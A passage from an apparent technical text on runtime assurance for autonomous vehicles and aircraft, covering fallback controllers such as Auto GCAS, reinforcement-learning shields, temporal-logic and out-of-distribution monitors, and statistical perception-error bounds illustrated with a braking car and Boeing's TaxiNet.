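The oscillation near the altitude floor came from a deliberate choice to leave the pilot some control. As λ rose and fell, influence shifted back and forth between the pilot's command and the fallback's correction. A larger λ near the floor would have reduced the oscillation, but also the pilot's authority. Guardrails also intervened earlier than necessary near the floor, and the aircraft lost speed rapidly in some tests. The researchers propose further limits on pitch and on the angle of the wings to the airflow to prevent this.

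The guarantee applies to a simplified model that treats the aircraft as a point mass and ignores wind. The flights provide limited statistical evidence. Even if the fourteen scenarios were independent and representative, fourteen successes would show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below 19%.

The X-62A's "safety trips" date from the late 1990s and monitor more than 200 limits, according to The Air Current. When the aircraft approaches a limit, the trips disconnect the experimental controller, stabilize the aircraft and hand control to a human safety pilot. They remained in place when AI began flying the aircraft in late 2022 and during a dogfight between AI and a human pilot in September 2023. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, said that every test was therefore no riskier than normal F-16 flying. But this arrangement needs a skilled human ready to take over, which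 a driverless car does not have.

### Automatic ground collision avoidance

Fighter pilots can lose consciousness in tight turns or become disoriented, and then fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. The company developed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) with the Air Force Research Laboratory and NASA. The system predicts the path of a recovery manoeuvre and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. If the aircraft will soon have too little room for this manoeuvre, Auto GCAS rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g until the aircraft is clear of the terrain.

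In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. The F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds, while the instructor repeatedly radioed the student to recover. Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft out of its dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The US Air Force has used the system since 2014. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (December 2026) reported that the system had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, citing Tal Galaor, head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli arm. Lockheed Martin gives the same total on a page whose plans for new installations date from about 2019, so the true number may be higher. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft.

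These counts are strong evidence that the system can save lives, but they do not measure how often it fails or intervenes unnecessarily. Air Combat Command reports 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure over 103 test flights. If those recoveries were independent and representative of real emergencies, the failure rate would be below about 0.2% with 95% confidence.

The F-35 has also had the system since 2019, Israel plans to install it on its F-16s, and Aviation Week reports similar plans for two types of US Navy jet.

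This work also led to ASTM F3269, an industry standard for aircraft with complex or untrusted software, which ASTM International first published in 2017. Hook and Skoog's *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17* describes its main parts. A trusted input manager handles the sensor data, a safety monitor looks for danger, and a switch replaces the untrusted system's commands with those of a recovery controller.

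Hook and Skoog's design has separate monitors for terrain, other aircraft and forbidden airspace, because several simple monitors are easier to verify than one complex monitor. Two monitors may require different manoeuvres at the same time, so another component compares the consequences and gives priority to preventing the most serious, for example by protecting human life before the aircraft.

### The cost of false interventions

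A fallback that takes over unnecessarily can be dangerous, for example if a car brakes hard in front of heavy traffic. It can also lead people to disable the system. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* describes a pilot who warned that a single false recovery would probably cause pilots to turn off Auto GCAS.

The designers therefore ranked their requirements in an unusual order: first do no harm, then do not interfere, then prevent collisions. The system does not act during landing or aerial refuelling, or when a supporting subsystem has failed. Pilots can interrupt a recovery, choose a mode with smaller safety margins for low flying, or switch the system off. Each exception reduces false interventions but leaves some situations unprotected.

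In a 1995 study to decide how early a recovery could begin, pilots flew towards the ground and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, the designers decided that an automatic recovery is not a nuisance if it starts less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment, because an attentive pilot would already have acted by then.

At 20 m/s, the car travels 30 m in 1.5 seconds, so by the same standard a switch between 44 and 74 m from the lorry would be acceptable. This range allows for a few metres of sensor error. But if the distance estimate could be wrong by 40 m, no switching distance would both guarantee safety and avoid nuisance interventions. Better perception therefore reduces false interventions as well as accidents.

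The right balance between false alarms and missed dangers depends on the system. An unnecessary recovery can ruin a fighter pilot's mission, whereas a lift door that reopens without reason delays passengers by only a few seconds. Lift designers can therefore accept many more false alarms to avoid closing the door on someone.

### Shields for reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a controller learns by trial and error from rewards, so it may try dangerous actions during training. A *shield* blocks these actions. A common type uses a model with finitely many states and actions, so a computer can work out in advance which actions are safe.

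Suppose the model measures distance in cells and speed in cells per step. At each step, the car slows down by one, keeps its speed or speeds up by one, then moves forward at the new speed. The computer starts with all collision-free states. It deletes every state in which each available action could lead to a collision or a deleted state, and repeats this until nothing changes.

The first round deletes the state with speed 2 and no free cells ahead, because the car moves one cell even if it brakes. The second round deletes speed 3 with two free cells, because braking leads to the state just deleted. The car can always avoid a collision from the remaining states, and the shield permits only actions certain to keep the car in those states. At speed 3, it permits only braking when there are four free cells, but all three actions when there are ten.

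The shield can be active during and after training. A controller that always trained with a shield may never have learned to avoid the blocked actions, so removing the shield later could be dangerous.

The guarantee is exact for the model, but a real car does not move in whole cells. The model must therefore include every transition that the real car could make from any point within a cell. Smaller cells describe the motion more accurately but increase the number of states. Each additional variable also multiplies that number, as in Hamilton–Jacobi analysis. The shield must also identify the car's state correctly. A later section covers shields that allow for faulty perception.

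### Systems without a simple safe fallback

A serious objection to relying on a fallback controller is that many systems have no simple safe fallback. Stopping works for a car behind a broken-down lorry, but a car that stops in a fast motorway lane may be hit from behind. A walking robot that freezes in mid-stride may fall over, and an aeroplane cannot stop in the air.

Sometimes a more elaborate manoeuvre solves the problem. A car can steer to the side of the road before it stops, an aircraft can circle in clear airspace, and a spacecraft can enter an orbit that avoids other objects. But the car needs a free hard shoulder, and the aircraft will eventually run out of fuel. Mehmood and colleagues suggest that a group of aircraft could fly in circles that do not intersect, to give humans time to intervene.

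Black-Box Simplex makes complicated fallbacks easier to use because engineers no longer have to prove in advance that the fallback works from every state. It still needs an initial safe plan, an accurate model, and a final state or manoeuvre that is safe indefinitely. If the system enters a situation where no safe plan exists, checking plans faster will not help.

Even a reliable fallback protects only against the dangers in its specification. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) simulated a car whose route planner sometimes skipped required checkpoints, entered restricted areas or used up too much of its travel budget. A Simplex-style monitor that checked only driving safety detected none of these faults, and the car completed 44% of its missions, the same as without a monitor. With a monitor that also predicted whether the car could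 still complete its mission, the car completed 73% of its missions and entered a restricted area in 15% of runs, down from 31%.

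## Monitoring requirements and unfamiliar inputs during operation

A fallback controller helps only if something triggers it in time. The component that triggers it is a *monitor*, which checks the running system against a requirement or an assumption. For example, one monitor might check whether the car keeps its distance from the lorry, and another whether the camera images resemble the perception module's training data.

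### Checking a written requirement

Engineers call the checking of a formal requirement during operation *runtime verification*. They often write the requirement in *signal temporal logic* (STL), whose basic statements compare a quantity with a limit, such as d > 5 for a distance above 5 m. Two operators add time windows, in seconds from now:

- **Always:** □[0,3] (d > 5) means that the distance stays above 5 m for the next 3 seconds.
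- **Eventually:** ◇[0,5] (v < 0.1) means that the speed drops below 0.1 m/s at some point in the next 5 seconds.

The operators can be nested. For example, □[0,60] (d < 5 → ◇[0,2] (v < 0.1)) means that whenever the distance falls below 5 m during the next minute, the car stops within 2 seconds.

Deshmukh, Donzé and colleagues (2015), in *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic*, also give each formula a margin, which is positive if the formula holds and negative if it fails. The margin of d > 5 is d − 5. "Always" takes the smallest margin in its window and "eventually" takes the largest. The margin of the first formula is therefore

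ρ = min (d(t) − 5), for t from 0 to 3.

Suppose the car is 47 m from the lorry at 20 m/s and brakes fully. The monitor receives one measurement per second.

| Time | Distance | Possible final margin | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 47 m | −5 to 42 m | Unknown |
| 1 s | 29.5 m | −5 to 24.5 m | Unknown |
| 2 s | 17 m | −5 to 12 m | Unknown |
| 3 s | 9.5 m | 4.5 m | True |

The range in the third column covers every way the run could continue. Its lower end stays at −5 m until the window closes, because the distance could still fall to 0. A violation can be certain before the window closes. If the car had started braking at 34 m, it would be 4 m from the lorry after two seconds, and the formula would be false whatever happened in the third second. With "eventually", by contrast, the monitor can confirm the formula early but can declare it false only at the end of the window. *mstlo* (2026),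 a monitoring tool, lets users choose between waiting for the full window and receiving a verdict as soon as it is certain.

A monitor can reach a verdict earlier if it takes the plant's limits into account. After two seconds the car is moving at 10 m/s. If it can accelerate at no more than 3 m/s², it will travel at most 11.5 m in the next second and stay at least 5.5 m from the lorry. The monitor can therefore report "true" a second before the window closes.

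Another way to avoid "unknown" is to ask about the past, for instance whether the distance stayed above 5 m for the last 3 seconds. This always has an answer, but it gives no advance warning. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor of this kind, which uses images to estimate the margin by which a requirement was met and subtracts an allowance for error. In tests on overhead views drawn from Waymo's recordings of real traffic, the resulting lower bound was correct at least 90% of the time at a randomly chosen moment, as intended. For a requirement about clearance ahead over the last 0.4 seconds, the monitor could confirm safety in 96.9% of time steps. For a harder requirement, which held 62% of the time, it could confirm safety in only 32.6%. This fell to 4.3% when the bound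 had to be correct throughout a recording with 90% probability.

### Predicting a violation

A *predictive monitor* forecasts the plant's next few states, computes the margin of that forecast and subtracts an allowance based on errors in past runs to get a lower bound. If the forecast margin for the braking car is 4.5 m and 90% of past forecasts were at most 2 m too optimistic, a 2 m allowance gives a bound of 2.5 m and the monitor raises no alarm. With a 6 m allowance, the bound would be −1.5 m and the monitor would raise an alarm. The next section derives such allowances.

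In *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) tested a monitor that predicts the next five states from the last five. It adjusts its allowance for prediction error according to how often recent errors exceeded it. It also stores the runs it predicted badly so engineers can train additional predictors on them.

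In one simulated test, a neural network used 21 laser distance readings to steer a small car through a corridor 1.5 m wide. The car had to stay more than 0.3 m from the points marking the walls. The researchers removed five of the readings. In another test, a racing car that had trained with one other car on the track encountered up to five others. *Recall* is the share of violations that the monitor predicted, and *precision* is the share of its alarms that were correct. The monitor could warn of a violation at most five steps ahead.

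| Test | Monitor | Recall | Precision | Warning (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five readings missing | Forecast only | 48% | 100% | 2.9 |
| | With adaptive allowance | 56% | 92% | 3.1 |
| | With allowance and extra predictors | 94% | 76% | 4.8 |
| Up to five other cars | Forecast only | 82% | 71% | 4.2 |
| | With adaptive allowance | 97% | 54% | 4.9 |
| | With allowance and extra predictors | 98% | 59% | 4.9 |

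When readings were missing, most of the improvement came from predictors trained on runs with that same fault, so 56% is the more realistic figure for a new fault. The guarantee also applies only to the average over a long run, so the allowance can still be too small during a few critical seconds.

A larger limitation is that the monitor received the exact positions of the car and all obstacles, so the missing readings affected only the controller. On a real car, the monitor and controller might both depend on the same faulty sensor.

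*Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) offers a probability for each prediction instead of a long-run average. The method requires engineers to know a limit on how far real operation differs statistically from the calibration runs. Lin and colleagues estimated this difference in their own tests, and in every setting it was larger than an earlier version of the method could allow for.

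### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

If a monitor relies on the perception module's distance estimate, engineers also need some sign of when that estimate is wrong. The simplest check compares measured conditions with the operating domain. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) does this for a network that finds runways in images taken during landing. The limits include a distance of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles along the approach and a roll angle of at most 10 degrees. Only 64% of the images in an existing training set met the limits. A second check flags images with extreme brightness, colour saturation, detail or number of edges, but neither check would detect an oddly shaped lorry in good light.

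Detectors of unfamiliar content mostly use one of three scores:

- **Distance in feature space.** The network's internal activations turn an image x into a list of numbers z(x). The score is the average squared distance from z(x) to its k nearest neighbours in the training data, (1/k) Σ |z(x) − zᵢ|².
- **Reconstruction error.** A second network learns to compress training images and restore them. The score is |x − x̂|², where x̂ is the restored image, and it tends to be larger for images unlike those in training.
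- **Disagreement.** Several models process the same input, and the score measures how much their outputs differ. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) compares the robot's controller with a second one trained independently.

Each score needs an alarm threshold. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) sets it at the 95th percentile of scores from normal runs (50 for each simulated task and 10 for a real one), aiming for false alarms in about 5% of normal runs. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) calibrates its thresholds in a similar way but warns that the guarantee does not strictly hold in deployment, where hardware wears out and conditions change.

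Engineers also cannot use normal runs to estimate how many failures the detector will miss. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) guarantees a limit on misses, but its method needs labelled examples of the condition it has to detect, and engineers have no such examples for truly unfamiliar inputs.

Current results on driving data are weak. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) tested ways to monitor a detector that finds road users in laser scans. In 15.25% of the test scans, the detector made an error, meaning that it missed or badly misplaced at least one road user in a corridor 50 m long and 11 m wide ahead of the car. The paper measured how often a monitor gave a random scan with an error a higher score than a random scan without one. Guessing would achieve 50%, and feature distance achieved 61.7%. The detector's own confidence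 achieved only 43.6%, probably because scans with more objects contain both more errors and more confident detections. The best monitor, which learned from labelled errors and used four scans in a row, reached 70.4%. When set to catch 95% of the errors, it raised false alarms on 76% of the scans without errors.

In *RESETTLE*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that feature distances overlapped too much to reliably separate successful from failed runs of general-purpose robot controllers. Their method instead samples two actions from the same controller and intervenes if the actions differ strongly at two decisions in a row. In 10,030 simulated test cases, this raised the success rates of three controllers by 3.7 to 8.7 percentage points, although these figures combine the effects of detection and correction. The method can also miss an error when both samples give the same wrong action.

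Collecting evidence over time can make detection more accurate, but it delays the alarm. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) reports that the detector scores 95% when it has full knowledge of how conditions will change, and 89.5% on the same measure when it has none. Without that knowledge, the average delay rises from 8.2 to 12.4 steps. If each step took 0.1 seconds, a car at 20 m/s would travel about 16 to 25 m before the alarm.

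Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would sometimes flag safe situations and miss dangerous ones. Lin and colleagues tested a neural network that balanced a pole on a cart, varying gravity and the pole's length and mass. Many of the resulting motions were very unlike those in training, yet the network kept the pole up with a comfortable margin. Dario and colleagues point out that networks also make mistakes on familiar inputs.

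*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and Liu, 2024) proves that in some settings no algorithm can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs reliably. For example, if a pale lorry in fog produces the same image as an empty foggy road, no detector can accept one and reject the other. Fang and colleagues note that the conditions of their theorems may not hold in some practical cases. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) turns several of the negative results into positive ones by relaxing the definition of learnability. Broadly, the stricter definition requires one amount of training data to be enough in every case, while the looser one lets the amount depend on the case, so engineers may be able to learn a good detector without knowing in advance how much data it needs.

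### What a monitor adds to a guarantee

A dangerous perception error goes unhandled if it occurs and the monitor misses it. By the definition of conditional probability,

P(unhandled error) = P(error) × P(miss | error).

The last term is the probability that the monitor misses an error *given that the perception module has made one*. It can be far higher than the monitor's average miss rate. Suppose the perception module makes a dangerous error in one of every 1,000 approaches to an obstacle, and the monitor would detect any error except in dense fog, which covers 1% of approaches. The monitor's average miss rate is then 1%, but its benefit depends on how many of the errors occur in fog.

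| Share of perception errors that occur in dense fog | Approaches with an unhandled error |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 2,000 |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 |

In the first row, fog has no effect on the perception module, and the monitor makes the car a hundred times safer. In the last row, the monitor has the same 1% average miss rate but adds nothing. A monitor that uses the same camera, or was trained on the same images, may well be closer to the last row.

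Testers should measure the monitor's miss rate on real perception errors. To show with 95% confidence that this rate is below 1%, the monitor must detect all of about 300 errors. At one error per 1,000 approaches, this takes 300,000 approaches, as many as testers would need to show directly that unhandled errors occur in fewer than 1 in 100,000 approaches. Deliberately inserting errors takes far fewer approaches, but the result applies only to errors like the inserted ones.

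The rarer dangerous errors are, the larger the share of a monitor's alarms that are false. Suppose a dangerous error occurs in one second out of 10,000, and the monitor detects 99% of these errors but raises a false alarm in 1% of all other seconds. In a million seconds, or about 278 hours of driving, it raises 99 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones. Fewer than one alarm in 100 is correct, and a false alarm occurs every 100 seconds on average. For half the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01%.

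Requiring two alarms in a row would achieve this if false alarms were independent, but successive images are so similar that the improvement would be smaller. More frequent hazards do not always help either. When Yatbaz and colleagues' best monitor is set to catch 95% of errors, an alarm raises the probability of an error only from 15% to 18%. The absence of an alarm is more informative, lowering the probability to about 4%.

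### Dissimilar monitors on a taxiing aircraft

One way to avoid shared failures is to use monitors that work on different principles. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a demonstration by Collins Aerospace in which a neural network steers a taxiing aircraft. The network uses camera images to estimate the position of the centreline. Three monitors estimate the aircraft's sideways distance from that line without using the network.

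| Monitor | Method | When the system uses it |
|---|---|---|
| GPS | Adds up measured velocity over time | By default |
| Computer vision | Finds the painted line by conventional edge and pattern detection | When GPS is unavailable or less accurate |
| Inertial | Adds up measured acceleration over time | When neither of the others is available |

A selector chooses the monitor with the highest confidence. A second component then commands the aircraft to travel at normal speed, slow down or halt, depending on where it would come to rest after braking. Collins generated both components from formal specifications, with proofs of correctness. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the estimates time to improve, so a doubtful reading does not have to leave the aircraft stopped on a runway. A fourth monitor checks whether the camera images resemble the training data, which helps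 the system decide when to resume after slowing or stopping.

To provoke errors, the engineers trained one version of the network only on morning images and ran it at 4 p.m., and trained another only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. In both cases the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. These tests show that the design can limit the effects of one kind of defect, but Cofer gives no rates of missed errors or false alarms.

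The monitors are also not fully independent. Changes in light can affect both the computer-vision monitor and the network, though not GPS or inertial measurements. The computer-vision monitor also corrects the GPS position and can supply the inertial monitor's starting point, so its errors can spread to the other monitors. The inertial monitor is useful only briefly, because a constant error of 0.01 m/s² in measured acceleration becomes a position error of 0.5 m after 10 seconds and 18 m after a minute.

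This approach suits taxiing because a database lists where the runways are, but a car approaching a lorry that has just broken down would need a second way to measure the distance, such as radar. Cofer asks whether engineers can always build monitors that are easier to verify than the network they check. Dario and colleagues see no straightforward alternative to a neural network for many vision tasks.

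## Modelling the errors of sensors and perception

Monitors catch some perception errors as they happen, but a guarantee about the whole loop also needs a *perception-error model*, a mathematical description of how far, and how often, the estimate differs from the true state. Engineers can write equations for a car's motion but not for the picture its camera will take. That picture depends on the two numbers that describe the braking car, but also on the lorry's paint, the angle of the sun and the rain on the lens. Engineers can use optics to predict where the lorry's outline falls in the image, but not the brightness of every pixel. Laser sensors are also hard to model. Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*, note that models which trace each laser beam cannot easily account for stray reflections.

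Engineers therefore either describe the error in the estimate directly, without modelling the image, or train another network to produce the images.

| Model | Data it needs | What it claims |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed error bound | Physical knowledge of the sensor, or measured errors from the whole operating domain | The error stays below one limit everywhere |
| State-dependent bound | Measured errors from complete runs | The error stays below a limit that varies with the state |
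| Perception contract | A safety proof for the controller, then labelled images to test the network | The system is safe if every estimate stays within a permitted range |
| Markov chain of missed detections | Labelled video in its original order | The probability of any sequence of misses and noisy estimates |
| Confusion matrix | Many labelled images for each state | The probability of each estimate in each state |
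| Generative camera model | Images paired with the state in which the camera took them | The model's images cover those the camera will take |

### Perception contracts and missed detections

A *perception contract* is a limit on perception error, derived from how much error the controller can tolerate. Suppose the braking car travels at 20 m/s, updates its braking command ten times a second, and brakes fully whenever its estimated margin is below 5 m. It stays safe if it always brakes when the true margin is below 2 m. It will do so as long as the distance estimate is at most 3 m too high in those states, and this condition is the contract. The contract does not limit errors while the lorry is far away, and it permits any underestimate, because underestimates only make the car brake early.

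Engineers can derive such a contract without looking at any images, and then test the network against it. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* that contracts ensure safety when the network meets them, but cannot quantify safety when it does not. For example, if the network meets the contract on 99.9% of images, the contract alone does not give the probability of a collision.

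Sometimes the network misses the lorry altogether and gives no distance estimate, so an error bound does not apply. A *Markov chain*, a random process whose next state depends only on its current one, can model these misses with two states, "detected" and "missed". In the "detected" state, the network outputs the true distance plus continuous random noise, for example from a normal distribution.

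Suppose the chance of a miss is 0.1% after a detection but 90% after another miss. In the long run, the network misses the lorry in 0.001/(0.001 + 0.1) of images, or about 1%. At 20 m/s, the car loses 10 m of its stopping room during five misses in a row. If misses were independent, the chance of missing the lorry in any given five consecutive images would be about 1 in 10 billion. With the Markov chain, it is 0.0099 × 0.9⁴, or about 1 in 150. Both models have the same average miss rate, so testers can only tell them apart by examining consecutive images.

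### Deriving a bound from past errors

*Conformal prediction* uses a sample of past errors to bound the next one, without assuming that the errors follow a particular distribution. It does assume *exchangeability*, meaning that reordering the past errors and the next one would not change their joint distribution.

Suppose testers have measured n errors. By exchangeability, the next error is equally likely to take any rank among all n + 1 errors, from smallest to largest. The chance that it is among the k smallest is therefore k/(n + 1), and in that case it is no larger than the k-th smallest past error. Ties can only raise this probability, so

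P(next error ≤ k-th smallest past error) ≥ k/(n + 1).

For a failure probability of at most δ, the right-hand side must be at least 1 − δ. The smallest whole number that achieves this is

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − δ)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 999 past errors and δ = 1%, k is 990. If the 990th smallest overestimate is 1.8 m, the next overestimate will be at most 1.8 m with a probability of at least 99%.

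If k is larger than n, no past error is large enough to serve as the bound, and the method can only return infinity. A finite bound requires

n ≥ 1/δ − 1.

For δ = 1%, this is 99 errors, and the bound is the largest of them. For a failure probability of one in a million, the number of errors is 999,999.

The probability is an average over possible sets of calibration data as well as over the next error. Some sets contain too few large errors by chance, which makes the bound too low. If testers collect 99 independent errors and use the largest as the bound, about one set in 20 gives a bound that future errors exceed more than 3% of the time, because 0.97⁹⁹ is about 5%. With 999 errors and the tenth largest as the bound, that 3% falls to about 1.6%. Testers who use the largest error and want 95% confidence that their bound fails less than 1% of the time need about 300 errors, the same number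 as in the earlier example of clean test runs.

The probability also averages over driving conditions. Suppose 5% of driving is in fog, and errors exceed the bound in 20% of foggy images but never in clear weather. The overall failure rate is 1%, as guaranteed, but the rate in fog is 20 times as high.

### One observation per run

A bound on the next error covers only one image, but the braking car has to be safe for a minute, which is 600 steps. Geng and colleagues describe a common workaround, which is to calibrate a separate bound for each time step and combine them with the union bound. For a total risk of 1%, the risk limit for each step is 0.01/600, as calculated earlier, so each bound needs about 60,000 past errors.

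Testers would strictly need 60,000 separate drives, each supplying one error per time step. A hundred minutes of driving would produce 60,000 images, but successive images show nearly the same scene, so their errors are not exchangeable with an error from a new drive.

They can instead record only the largest error in each run and apply the rank argument to these maxima. Then 99 runs are enough to give a finite bound that covers the whole next run with a probability of at least 99%. The errors within a run may depend on one another in any way, but the runs must be exchangeable, which requires the same mix of conditions and starting states, and the same controller.

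This approach can also give a smaller bound. In the earlier example of bell-curve errors with a standard deviation of 1 m, the union bound required an allowance of 4.15 m for the minute. If the errors were independent from step to step, using the largest error in each run would give almost the same figure. But if each run had one constant error, caused for example by a slightly tilted camera, the largest error would be that constant, and an allowance of 2.3 m would be enough.

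Once engineers have an error bound for the whole run, they can use the worst-case methods of earlier sections. A verifier computes the reachable sets by assuming that the error can take any value up to the bound at every step. The true state can leave these sets only after an error exceeds the bound, so it stays inside them throughout the run with a probability of at least 99%. If the sets contain no collision, the probability of a collision during the run is therefore at most 1%.

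### Bounds that depend on the state

A single bound must cover the largest errors anywhere in the run, even if they occur where they do little harm. Suppose the distance estimate can be 6 m too high when the lorry is more than 60 m away, but only 1.5 m too high when it is closer. With perfect sensing, the car at 20 m/s brakes at 42 m. With a single bound of 6 m, it must brake at an estimated 48 m, although the error at that range never exceeds 1.5 m. With a separate bound for distances up to 60 m, it can wait until an estimated 43.5 m.

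Waite and colleagues divide the states into M regions and calibrate each one separately. For each region, they record the largest error in every past run while the system was inside that region. They apply the conformal formula to these errors with a failure probability of δ/M. By the union bound, the chance of exceeding any of the regional bounds during a run is at most δ. With more regions, the bounds can follow the errors more closely, but each bound needs a lower failure probability and therefore more data. For δ = 1%, two regions need at least 199 runs and ten need at least 999.

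The researchers tested the method on "mountain car", a standard simulation in which a weak car must rock back and forth in a valley to reach the top of a hill. A network estimated the car's position from a blurred image, and the controller received the exact speed. They used 500 runs to choose the regions and another 1,500 to calculate the bounds, because reusing runs would break exchangeability. When choosing the regions, they gave extra weight to early errors, which have the most time to enlarge the reachable sets. The table compares the results with those of Cleaveland and colleagues' method, whose bound varies with time instead of state. All the guarantees cover 90 steps with 95% probability.

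| Error bound | Size of largest reachable set | Average computing time |
|---|---|---|
| One region | 0.939 | 1,066 s |
| Three regions | 0.203 | 2,084 s |
| Seven regions | 0.115 | 5,249 s |
| Varying with time | 0.225 | 1,044 s |

With seven regions, the largest set was about half the size of the one from the time-based method, but the calculation took five times as long. A reachable set that overlaps two regions has two possible error bounds, and the verifier must follow both. The choice of boundaries also matters, since seven regions of equal width gave a largest set of 0.203, no better than three regions with well-chosen boundaries.

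Geng and colleagues extended the method to several state variables and let the permitted risk differ between regions. Assigning most of the 5% to a region with occasional large errors lowers its bound considerably, while a stricter limit in a region with small errors raises the bound there only slightly. They also merged overlapping branches of the calculation to save time. For regions that no calibration run visited, they used the bound from a neighbouring region. If the reachable sets extend into such a region, the bound used there is not based on measurements from that region.

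### The taxiing aircraft

A network that is often wrong by 2 m can have the same error bound as one that is wrong by 2 m once a day. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) captures the difference by modelling the probability of each error. It studies an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centreline of a taxiway. TaxiNet, the system's 24-layer network, estimates the aircraft's sideways position and heading from a colour image of 360 by 200 pixels.

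The researchers replaced the camera and network with a table of probabilities. They divided positions up to 8 m either side of the centreline into five bands, and headings up to 35° either side of straight ahead into three. They then ran TaxiNet on 11,108 labelled images from Boeing and counted how often each true value led to each estimate. Such a table of counts is a *confusion matrix*. The one for heading is:

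| True heading | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 (67.5%) | 2,139 (30.4%) | 148 (2.1%) |
| Left | 91 (4.3%) | 2,010 (95.7%) | 0 |
| Right | 744 (37.7%) | 211 (10.7%) | 1,017 (51.6%) |

Dividing each count by the total for its row gives the probabilities in brackets. TaxiNet estimated the heading band correctly for 70% of the images and the position band for 62%. Most position errors were between neighbouring bands. TaxiNet confused the left of the centreline with the right for only eight images.

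These probabilities turn the closed loop into a Markov chain with 15 ordinary states, one for each combination of position and heading, plus states for failure. If α(s, y) is the probability of estimate y in state s, g is the controller and f is the aircraft's motion, the probability of moving from s to s′ is

P(s, s′) = Σ α(s, y), summed over every estimate y for which f(s, g(y)) = s′.

For example, suppose the aircraft is on the centreline and pointing straight ahead, but TaxiNet estimates that it is heading left. The controller turns it right, which takes it into the next band with a heading to the right. If TaxiNet repeats the mistake, the aircraft turns further right and exceeds the heading limit.

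A *probabilistic model checker* is a program that calculates the exact probability of reaching a failure state in such a chain. The researchers used one called PRISM, which answered a query over 30 steps in less than 0.1 seconds. The number of weights in TaxiNet does not affect this calculation, because the chain represents TaxiNet only by the probabilities of its estimates.

They also added a *run-time guard*, a check that rejects images on which TaxiNet is likely to be wrong. Using 5,554 other images, they searched for patterns in the network's internal activations that accompanied errors of more than 1 m or 5°. The resulting rules rejected 1,983 of the 11,108 images, or 17.9%. On the rest, the share of correct estimates rose to 76% for heading and 66% for position. After a rejection, the system takes another picture, and it aborts after ten rejections in a row.

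Multiplying out the probabilities in the published model gives the following chances of failure for an aircraft that starts on the centreline and points straight ahead. A run ends at its first failure.

| Moves | Leaves the taxiway, no guard | Leaves the taxiway, with guard | Turns too far, no guard | Turns too far, with guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.9% | 0.4% | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| 9 | 7% | 4% | 9% | 4% |
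| 29 | 21% | 14% | 25% | 13% |

Over 29 moves, the guard reduces the total chance of failure from about 46% to 27%. The model is too coarse for these figures to predict how often a real aircraft would fail, because a single wrong command can move the simulated aircraft across a whole 3.2 m band. The comparison between the versions with and without the guard is more informative than either figure.

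The counts also come from a sample, so the true probabilities may differ. The researchers used a second tool to turn the counts into confidence intervals for the chance of failure. This calculation was much slower than PRISM and could not go beyond four steps within two hours.

### Do errors repeat from one image to the next?

The Markov chain draws a new, independent estimate at every step. Păsăreanu and colleagues say this assumes that the distribution of images never changes and that the test images are independent samples from it. But if a shadow misleads TaxiNet in one image, the same shadow is probably in the next and may mislead it again.

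According to the published probabilities, the aircraft without a guard has a 1% chance of failing within two moves if errors are independent. If the first two images always led to the same command, that chance would rise to 39%, because the first command is a turn in 39% of runs and a second turn in the same direction exceeds the heading limit. This is an extreme case, and such persistence would also protect the other 61% of runs, in which the aircraft would continue straight ahead.

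The guard depends on the same assumption. If rejections are independent, the chance of ten in a row is 0.179¹⁰, or about 3 in 100 million. But if darkness causes them, ten in a row could be nearly as likely as one, and the aircraft would often have to abort.

Watson and colleagues provide direct evidence that the errors share a cause. They sorted Boeing's images by lighting and found that TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly in 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones. When the aircraft was on the centreline and pointing straight ahead, TaxiNet classified 964 bright images correctly and misclassified 44 as heading left. Of the dark images in the same position, it classified only 499 correctly and made the same mistake on 621.

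Each kind of lighting has its own confusion matrix, and a *scenario* is 20 steps in one kind of lighting. The table shows the highest possible chance of failure over two scenarios if the aircraft has at least a 90% chance of starting on the centreline and pointing straight ahead.

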